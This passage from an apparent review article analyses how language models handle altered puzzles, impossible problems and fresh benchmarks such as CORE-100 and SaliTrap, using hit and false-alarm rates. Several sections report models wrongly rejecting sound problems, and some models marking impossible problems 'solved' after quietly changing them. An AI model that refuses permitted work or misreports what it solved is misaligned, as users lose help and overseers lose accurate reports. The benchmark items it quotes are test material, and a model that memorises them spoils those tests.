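Prompts can easily produce this kind of change. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested manipulations meant to bias models toward one response. In the 14 comparisons where the rates had room to change, the manipulations reliably shifted the criterion every time, but sensitivity only three times. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in refusals of safe and unsafe requests.

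A warning about altered puzzles may therefore make a model assume a trick more often without making it read more accurately. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' warning prompt raised five open models' scores on altered puzzles, but those gains alone don't show whether the models read more accurately or only assumed tricks more often. The best hint in Jang and colleagues' study is stronger evidence of better reading, because it raised scores on altered problems without lowering them on the originals.

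### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues measured how often models look for a trick in a plain question. In one of their 30 genuine riddles, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The solution is that the last person took the basket with the egg still in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

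Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, under a prompt that required one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A judge model labelled each answer "inventive" if it relied on a trick or an unusual reading, and "literal" if it took the question at face value. The judge's labels agreed well with a person's labels for 240 of the answers.

The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. Inventive readings accounted for 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles. By contrast, 57.6% of the human participants' errors on genuine riddles came from taking the question literally.

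These labels allow a rough signal-detection analysis, in which the signal is now a real trick. An inventive reading of a genuine riddle is a hit, and an inventive reading of an altered one is a false alarm. People had a hit rate of 63.3% and a false-alarm rate of 11.6%, while the models averaged 82.7% and 49.7%. Sensitivity was about 1.5 for people and just under 1 for the models. The criterion was 0.43 for people and −0.47 for the models, meaning that people were biased against seeing a trick and the models were biased towards seeing one.

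The next table gives the rates for each model. They are estimates from a regression that allows for differences between riddles, so they don't average to the raw figures above. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Inventive on genuine riddles | Inventive on altered riddles | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 3.4% | 3.80 | −0.08 |
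| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.8% | 37.3% | 1.59 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 63.3% | 1.59 | −1.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 36.0% | 1.36 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | 58.5% | 1.36 | −0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.6% | 63.7% | 1.36 | −1.03 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 85.9% | 41.8% | 1.28 | −0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 77.8% | 1.23 | −1.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | 68.4% | 0.98 | −0.97 |

Llama 3.3 wrongly treated 36% of the altered riddles as having a trick and GPT-4.1 did so for 58.5%, yet the two have the same sensitivity, meaning they are equally good at telling riddles with a trick from riddles without one. Llama made fewer false alarms because it gave fewer inventive answers to riddles of both kinds. Eight of the nine models have similar sensitivity and differ more in their criterion, which is how readily they give an inventive answer. The exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recognized nearly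 all the real tricks and almost never gave a trick answer when there was no trick. The smaller differences are uncertain, because with 30 riddles the 95% interval for Llama's false-alarm rate runs from 18% to 59%.

The false alarms also include both recitation and overcorrection, because the label "inventive" covers answers that repeat the original trick and answers that make up a new one. Recitation is probably a large part of the total, since memorized riddles are linked to errors on their altered versions. Counting the inventive answers that repeat the original solution would show how large.

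The hit rates are also flawed because the official answers to five of the genuine riddles are literal. One riddle describes something that looks and acts like a cat but isn't a cat, and the answer is a kitten. This analysis counts a correct literal answer to such a riddle as a missed trick, so it understates sensitivity for both people and models.

None of the models used a thinking mode, so the results don't show whether long reasoning makes a model more suspicious. Running the same 60 questions with thinking on would be a simple extension.

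### Puzzles that seemed too easy to R1

The best-known traces of a reasoning model doubting an easy question come from the blog of Vellum, a company that sells software for building AI applications. *Reasoning models are indecisive parrots* (2025) tested o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 27 altered puzzles. Vellum reports that R1 often called a puzzle "straightforward", assumed that it couldn't be so easy, and looked for hidden complexity. The printed excerpts show R1 looking for hidden complexity, but none shows it calling a puzzle "straightforward".

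In one puzzle, the task is to find the minimum number of races needed to identify the fastest of six horses. R1 correctly noted that one race would be enough if all six could run together. It then considered a limit of five horses per race, which is part of a well-known puzzle about 25 horses but not of this one. It suggested that the problem probably called for the approach used in "standard puzzles".

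Another puzzle is to match three switches to three bulbs when they are all in the same room, which can be done by trying each switch in turn. R1 answered as if it could enter the room only once, which is a condition of the original puzzle, where the bulbs can't be seen from the switches.

In the last example, the question is how many pairs of twins a room must hold for at least a 50% chance that two people share a birthday. R1 worked out that a single pair makes a shared birthday certain. Although 100% satisfies "at least 50%", R1 treated the two figures as conflicting and concluded that "there must be a different interpretation".

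In the first two traces, the complication that R1 found came from the original puzzle. Suspicion and recitation can therefore combine, when a model doubts that the question is as easy as it looks and takes the missing difficulty from the famous version. The same thing happened in the trace where the model dismissed the infertile rabbits as too trivial. Jang and colleagues' category of input distrust covers similar cases.

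A few excerpts from 27 puzzles can't show how common this is. Vellum doesn't give the number of attempts or describe any test on the original puzzles. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to look for a trick. In a comparison of o1 and R1 on 27 puzzles, probably the same ones, Vellum told the models that they were the best at solving "reasoning challenges", which gave them little reason to expect an easy question.

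### When suspicion is right

*From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (Rahman, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models notice planted faults in 363 mathematics problems. In a simple example, Lily receives 3 cookies and eats 5. The best of ten models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, pointed out the fault in 33.3% of the problems without a hint and in 95.9% with a hint that the problem might be faulty. All 363 problems were faulty, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The hint may have made the model read more carefully, made it more likely to call any problem faulty, or both.

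Sound problems are needed to test whether models see faults where there are none. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems*, used 150 unreasonable problems and their 150 sound originals, and report that models rarely found fault with the sound ones. They also tried a prompt that told models to check whether a question was reasonable before answering it, and concluded from the F1 scores that the prompt didn't make models find fault indiscriminately.

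Their figures support that conclusion for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5. F1 combines the hit rate with the number of false alarms, so with equal numbers of sound and unreasonable problems it is possible to work backwards:

FA = (2 × H ÷ F1) − H − 1

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5 had a hit rate of 32.6% and an F1 of 0.485, which implies false alarms on about 2% of sound problems. The critical prompt raised its hit rate to 88.0% and its F1 to 0.750:

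(2 × 0.880 ÷ 0.750) − 0.880 − 1 ≈ 0.47

The prompt made GPT-3.5 object to nearly half of the sound problems, and its sensitivity fell from about 1.6 to 1.3. The same prompt raised GPT-4's sensitivity from about 2.4 to 2.9, with hits rising from 74.6% to 94.6% and false alarms from about 4% to 11%.

Reasoning-trained models do well on the larger successor to this test, from Ma, Dai and colleagues' *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (2026). It has 1,129 unreasonable problems, each paired with its original. A response earns one point for fully explaining the fault and half a point for partly explaining it. R1 scored 81.5%, compared with 59.4% for V3, and Grok-3-Reasoning scored 89.1%. R1 also solved 95.9% of the originals, so if a false objection counts as a wrong answer, it objected to at most about 4% of them.

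On RoR-Bench's unsolvable problems, by contrast, R1 and V3 both scored 3.1%. The kind of fault may explain the difference. In one of Ma and colleagues' problems, Zaid earns $6,000, pays two thirds in rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700. This would leave him with minus $200, so the calculation exposes the fault. Longer reasoning is less likely to reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the calculation. This is conjecture, and R1 may have had an advantage on Ma and colleagues' faulty problems because it wrote the first drafts, which people then checked.

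The reasoning models often wrote long responses when they objected to a problem. The printed response to Zaid's problem leaves out more than 14,000 tokens, in which the model repeatedly apologizes and starts again.

Newer models can notice a fault and still not reject the problem. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and an impossible one. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but can't pull down. The loads must lift the beam's left end, but in the impossible version a gauge reading shows it moving down. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and marked the original "solved".

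Between them, Fable 5.1 and two other recent Claude models failed to reject 12 impossible problems. Eleven of the 12 replies identified the fault and answered a corrected version of the problem. A program that read only the status would miss the correction, which an engineer would see in the full reply.

False alarms were rare except in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 of the 30 sound problems and 10 of the 30 impossible ones. Its stated reason was always the difficulty of calculating by hand. Counting only rejected impossible problems would rank it above Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected 7, even though gpt-oss-120b rejected more sound problems than impossible ones and so has a sensitivity below zero. *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, avoids this problem by giving no credit for refusals that don't address whether the question is valid.

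Yang and Wang also changed the answer form for four Claude models, which could now mark a problem "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" but had to name the defect. Each cell gives the number of problems before and after the change.

| Model | Pairs | Impossible, rejected | Sound, rejected | Sound, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 28 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 0 → 2 | 24 → 19 |
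| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 1 → 0 | 29 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 2 | 11 → 7 |

More suspicion alone can't explain these results, because Opus 4.8 got better at telling impossible problems from sound ones. It rejected 21 more impossible problems and only 2 more sound ones. It also solved 5 fewer sound problems. At most 2 of those losses came from wrongly rejecting a sound problem, so a test that tracks only rejections would miss the rest.

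The scores vary more between runs than the table suggests. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three earlier runs with the old form, but only 12 in the run shown. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model had changed or the earlier runs had understated its variability. They ran each model at only one effort setting, so the study doesn't show how reasoning length affects either rate.

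### What sets the threshold

Training can set the threshold through its rewards. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) considers a model that solves about 10% of the solvable problems it attempts. Correctly rejecting an unsolvable problem earns 1 point, and wrongly rejecting a solvable one earns ρ points. Let p be the probability, as the model estimates it, that a problem is unsolvable. If a correct solution also earns 1 point, the average rewards are:

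- **Rejecting:** p + (1 − p) × ρ
- **Attempting:** (1 − p) × 0.1

With no penalty for a wrong rejection (ρ = 0), rejecting earns a higher expected reward once p passes 9%, so the model learns to reject problems that are very probably sound. A penalty of half a point raises the threshold to 37.5%, and one of 2 points raises it to 68%. In the experiments, half a point worked best. The 2-point penalty cut detection of unsolvable problems from 75.8% to 69.4% and raised accuracy on solvable ones only from 47.0% to 47.9%.

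This reasoning fits R1's low score on RoR-Bench's unsolvable problems, since its training rewarded it for reaching known answers. But R1 did well on Zaid's problem and others like it, so the reward isn't the only influence.

The threshold for declaring a problem unsolvable can also differ between languages. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested six ordinary models on 313 solvable and 1,102 unsolvable problems. Telling the models that they could declare a problem unsolvable made all of them do so more often. A Llama model adapted to Greek rejected more unsolvable problems in Greek than in English, but also more solvable ones. The researchers conclude that the adaptation lowered the threshold in Greek.

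### Genuine dilemmas as controls

Overcorrection can account for, at most, the errors a model makes on unaltered problems. On the original puzzles that Malek and colleagues used, o3 got 12% wrong and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6% wrong. Prompts can greatly increase such errors, as Yan and colleagues' instruction to read problems literally did for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

Himmelreich's results allow a similar estimate for moral dilemmas. When the prompt described the ordinary trolley problem, o3-mini recommended pulling the lever in all 100 answers and o3 in 94. A model that believed the five people were beyond saving should have recommended against it, so o3 can have made that error in at most 6 answers. This evidence is indirect because a verdict alone doesn't show how the model understood the scene. Records of answers to altered dilemmas, such as cpldcpu's notes, don't count how often the same models mistook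 the original for a trick.

A direct test would pair each genuine dilemma with an altered version that settles the answer. Every prompt would describe the scene in full without mentioning tricks, and each model would answer with its thinking mode on and off. Graders would record each reply's verdict separately from the facts it assumes. Treating the five people as dead would count as a hit when the prompt says they are dead. Treating them as dead when they are alive, or adding some other change to the ordinary dilemma, would count as a false alarm. A refusal would count as neither.

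The original Monty Hall problem and surgeon riddle belong in the set too. Both have accepted answers, so graders could check whether suspecting a trick also leads a model to the wrong answer.

The number of dilemmas matters more than the number of attempts at each one. With 50 genuine dilemmas, the difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 21% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, barely small enough to detect a 16-point gap. With 100 dilemmas, the standard error falls to about 4.6 points.

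Suppose thinking mode raises the hit rate on altered dilemmas from 50% to 80%. If false alarms on unaltered dilemmas stay at 5%, sensitivity rises from 1.64 to 2.49, and the model has become better at telling the two apart. If false alarms rise to 21%, sensitivity hardly changes, and the model is only more likely to treat any dilemma as altered. Repeating the test with a warning that some dilemmas may be altered would show whether the warning also raises false alarms.

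## General improvement or known variants learned

A model may answer altered problems correctly because they were in its training data. Researchers and hobbyists publish the altered versions, often with notes on how models got them wrong, and developers train later models on text from the web. A rising score on a public test set can therefore mean that newer models follow a problem's wording more accurately, or that they have learned the published variants.

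### Telling the two apart

The two explanations predict different results on alterations that nobody has published. A model that reads more carefully should improve on those about as much as on the public ones, whereas a model that has learned the public variants should improve mainly on them. Comparing the gains gives a rough estimate of how much the model learned from the published set:

gain from exposure = gain on published variants − gain on fresh variants

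The baseline has to be a model trained before the variants became public. Suppose such a model scores 40% on the published variants and 45% on fresh ones, and its successor scores 80% and 50% (invented figures). The successor gains 40 points on the published variants and 5 on the fresh ones, so about 35 points of the first gain come from exposure to the published variants. Because the calculation compares gains, the fresh set doesn't have to be exactly as hard as the published one.

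A model can also learn a type of change. If its training data included the trolley problem with five dead people, it might answer correctly when the five are mannequins but still fail on an altered version of a puzzle that no public set has altered. A good test would include both new variants that resemble public ones and variants of puzzles that no public set has altered. It would also include the original problems, to detect whether the model overcorrects by treating them as if they had been changed.

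### The Misguided Attention collection

cpldcpu's *Misguided Attention* shows how quickly such material spreads. cpldcpu put the collection on GitHub on May 20, 2024, under a licence that lets anyone copy it, and invited contributions. The November 2024 version has about 30 prompts, and the January 2025 version added more than 20.

Many of the prompts are trivialized puzzles. Others have become impossible or reverse the usual goal. In the original bridge and torch puzzle, four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes must cross a bridge at night with one torch, two at a time, and the best plan takes 17 minutes. One altered version changes the 2 to a 3 and still asks for a crossing in 17 minutes. The best plan now takes 20:

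3 (A and B cross) + 1 (A returns) + 10 (C and D cross) + 3 (B returns) + 3 (A and B cross) = 20

In a reversed Monty Hall problem, two doors hide cars and one hides a donkey. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another to show a car. The first pick is a car two times in three, so staying is best and switching usually wins the donkey. cpldcpu notes that most models recommended switching.

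cpldcpu reports steady improvement on these problems, particularly since o1, and set up an evaluation on a subset of the prompts to track it. But improvement on a public collection is what both explanations predict. A split by date would help. OpenAI released o1 before the January 2025 version appeared, so comparing o1's scores on the November prompts and the January additions would be a partial check, using GPT-4o's scores to allow for differences in difficulty. The check is only partial because contributors may have posted some of the additions elsewhere first.

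In July 2024, many leading models got the question "9.11 or 9.9 which number is larger?" wrong, but cpldcpu found that this didn't happen with slightly different decimals, such as 9.12. Since an error can depend on the exact question, a correction could also fix only that question.

The collection is less useful for exact scores. Most of the prompts have no official answer on the page, and cpldcpu concedes that the one about a surprise execution leaves room for interpretation. Because prompts have been added, scores on different versions also can't be compared directly.

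### Unlikely answers without a famous puzzle

Researchers can avoid the problem of published variants by using questions that a program can generate endlessly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview on tasks with a fixed rule, such as decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter is moved a set number of places along the alphabet. The rule alone determines the answer, so it shouldn't matter whether the decoded text is an ordinary sentence or an odd one.

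o1-preview's accuracy depended heavily on how probable the correct output was as text. On the shift cipher, it got 92% right when the correct output was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. It was also less accurate on improbable outputs in the other three tasks, which were decoding Pig Latin, reversing a list of words and swapping certain words with the ones before them. It usually wrote more reasoning tokens for improbable outputs.

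This tests the same tendency as the memo trap but doesn't require a famous phrase. In an invented example, "Absence makes the heart grow heavy" is encoded with a shift of three, so the last word becomes "khdyb". A model might decode that word as "fonder" instead of "heavy", because "fonder" is the more likely ending. The low-probability examples aren't altered versions of anything, so a model can't do well on them by learning a list of variants.

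However, some of the 45-point gap may come from legitimate help on the likely sentences rather than harm on the unlikely ones. If a model decodes one letter wrongly, it can often correct the mistake when the result should be normal English. Checking whether the wrong answers were more probable as text than the correct ones would separate the two effects.

McCoy and colleagues also compared common tasks with rarer versions, which is closer to altering a puzzle. For example, they compared sorting words alphabetically with sorting them in reverse, and a cipher shift of 13 with a shift of 12. On the standard examples, o1-preview did about equally well on both versions, unlike the five older models. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when using the second letter, although it used far more tokens for the second letter.

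The difference between common and rare versions returned when the examples got harder. With shift ciphers, the rare version was as easy as the common one when the answer was a likely sentence, but harder when the answer was less likely. Altered problems often have both difficulties, because they are unusual versions of familiar tasks and their answers differ from the familiar ones.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that any model that generates text by predicting it will lean towards probable text, including in its chain of thought. The second is that a reasoning model may judge competing lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look. The second cause would fit the trace in which a model rejected the infertile rabbits as too trivial, but nobody could check it in o1 because OpenAI hides that model's traces.

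No one seems to have directly repeated this analysis on newer models. The closest is a single example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), where DeepSeek-R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly but kept questioning its answer because the output "does not make sense in English". R1 failed to encode a text with a shift of three, even though its intermediate steps were right.

### The car wash question

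In February 2026, a new question spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post said to walk, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

The question resembles ordinary questions about short trips, where the usual answer is "walk", but it isn't an altered version of a famous puzzle. It is useful here because it became public on a known date, so earlier models can't have learned it in training.

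Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models, tested 53 of them within days. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 correctly said to drive on a single attempt. *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, a post by the test's author, reports that only five of those 11 were consistently right over ten attempts. GPT-5 was right seven times, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right. In a sample of 10,000 people, 71.5% chose driving.

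OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it can't have learned its seven correct answers from discussion of the question. Some models could evidently work out the answer without having seen it. But models did not improve steadily from one release to the next, since GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.

Publication didn't quickly fix the error either. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll, 13 of 49 models (27%) answered "drive", compared with 21% in the first test. The difference is well within chance, and the two lists of models may differ. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, an update of a small test from March 2026, also reports that most systems still failed.

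Prompts changed the result far more. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version 20 times under each of six conditions. The model was never right when given only the question, but was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly in all 100 attempts when given the instructions alone. When they were part of longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

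In the condition with six correct answers, only two of the six mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Five other answers mentioned this but did not recommend driving. These counts are approximate because a program searched the replies for set phrases, but they show why a correct answer to one question is weak evidence of careful reading.

### Fresh pairs that remove the requirement

A model that has learned "drive" as the answer to the car wash question would probably say "drive" even when the person is only going there to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues built CORE-100 to test for this. Each of its 100 scenarios has two versions, one with an unstated requirement and one in which a small edit removes it. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp.

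Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four raters agreed on the better action. They fixed the scenarios before showing them to any model, so the scores can't come from models having already seen them, and they didn't select scenarios because models failed on them. Each model then chose between two options seven times per version.

Selectivity is the share of answers that respect the requirement when it applies, minus the share that respect it when it doesn't apply. A model that always answers "drive" or always answers "walk" scores 0. Selectivity is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, in the terms used earlier for suspected tricks.

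| Model | Requirement applies: respects it | Requirement removed: still acts on it | Selectivity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 12% | 84.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 65.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 63.7 |
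| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 86.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the 11 models that passed Opper's test, which gave each model a single attempt, and it also did well on new scenarios. In these, it never missed a requirement that was present, but 18% of the time it acted on one that was absent. All ten models tested on the new scenarios acted on absent requirements more often than they missed real ones. The human figures overstate human performance because the same ratings helped to select the scenarios.

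These results suggest that the strongest models scored well because they read the questions better, rather than because they had learned the variants, at least on everyday questions like these. The results don't show steady progress, however, since only V4 Pro scored higher than R1, which first came out in January 2025. The R1 tested may have been an updated version, because the researchers used the versions available in July 2026. The top five scores are too close to rank with confidence.

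The models still make the car wash error. In scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, their answers met this requirement 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for the other kinds of scenario. GPT-5.4's answers met it only 47% of the time. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues looked more closely at seven open models by changing the distance to the car wash and measuring the preference for walking:

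preference = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

In all seven models, the preference for walking to the car wash over driving fell with distance, following nearly the same curve as in a question about going to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only shifted the curve towards driving. A model that understood that the car must be there would favour driving at every distance, but six of the models didn't favour it until the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

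The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly at every distance, but mainly because it has little preference for walking anywhere. For coffee 10 metres away, its preference for walking was only +0.9. Making the destination a car wash lowered that preference by about 2.5 on average, which leaves roughly −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 for driving. The model would have received full credit on a test at 50 metres.

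Extra instructions rarely improved selectivity. Telling four models to think step by step changed it by between −1.3 and +0.9 points. When a prompt told the models to imagine that the most obvious object or place was unavailable, R1 acted on a requirement 31 points more often in scenarios that had none, and its selectivity fell from 84 to about 53 points. A test containing only scenarios with a requirement would not have shown this drop, because R1's score on those hardly changed. Jo's car wash trials had no version in which walking was right, so they can't rule out a similar effect.

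CORE-100 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, though, because Li and colleagues left each model at its default reasoning setting and didn't compare the same model with thinking on and off. The step-by-step prompt is a poor substitute for that comparison, because R1 writes a long reasoning trace even without the prompt.

### Fresh items chosen to cause failures

Newer models look much worse on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that can't be carried out as described. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) hide each impossibility among numbers that prompt a calculation. For example, someone plans to carry water in a slotted spoon, or to use a photograph of banknotes as money. A response passes if it identifies the impossibility and doesn't then give a plan or result.

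The table compares SaliTrap with CORE-100. The "noticed" column adds the passes to the responses that recognized the problem but complied anyway or raised it too late. This total is calculated from the paper's published rates and doesn't appear in the paper itself.

| Model | SaliTrap, passed | SaliTrap, noticed the problem | CORE-100 selectivity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 80% | Not tested |
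| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 77% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 70% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 71% | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 57% | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 57% | 87.6 |

Much of the failure comes from models identifying the problem but not acting on it. V4 Pro identified the impossibility in more than half of its responses but rejected the request in only one out of seven. Yang and Wang found the same pattern in Claude models on impossible engineering problems.

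Of the four models that took both tests, the two DeepSeek models score highest on CORE-100 and lowest on SaliTrap. The answer format may explain this. CORE-100 offers two options, so the question itself includes an alternative to the obvious plan. SaliTrap asks for help with a plan, and the model has to refuse without being prompted to.

SaliTrap's scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that had made a strong reasoning model fail and rewrote those it handled too easily. They kept up to five versions of each scenario, so the 1,145 items may come from as few as 229 scenarios. Three warning prompts raised the scores of the two models tested with them, but the set has no sound requests, so those gains could come entirely from the models objecting more often to any request, sound or not.

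They also argue that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. They returned to requests that four models had recognized as impossible but complied with, and asked the models plainly about the relevant fact. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is unsurprising, because they had already noticed the problem. Asking about requests where the models had noticed nothing would be a stronger test.

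### Which models these tests cover

Of these fresh tests, only CORE-100 has matched controls, and the newest models tested on it are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. SaliTrap includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but has no matched controls. Neither includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, which are newer than both studies. Yang and Wang tested some later models, including Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, on matched engineering problems.

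None of these sets consists of altered famous puzzles, so they test the tendency to give a habitual answer more than the recall of a particular solution. The two can differ within one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never invented a trick in Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles, but it acted on missing requirements 17% of the time in CORE-100.

A new test set also remains unseen only until it is published. Li and colleagues are releasing all 100 scenarios with the human ratings, so later models may learn those pairs. Keeping half of a new set private would let testers measure the gain from exposure directly, by comparing each later model's improvement on the two halves.
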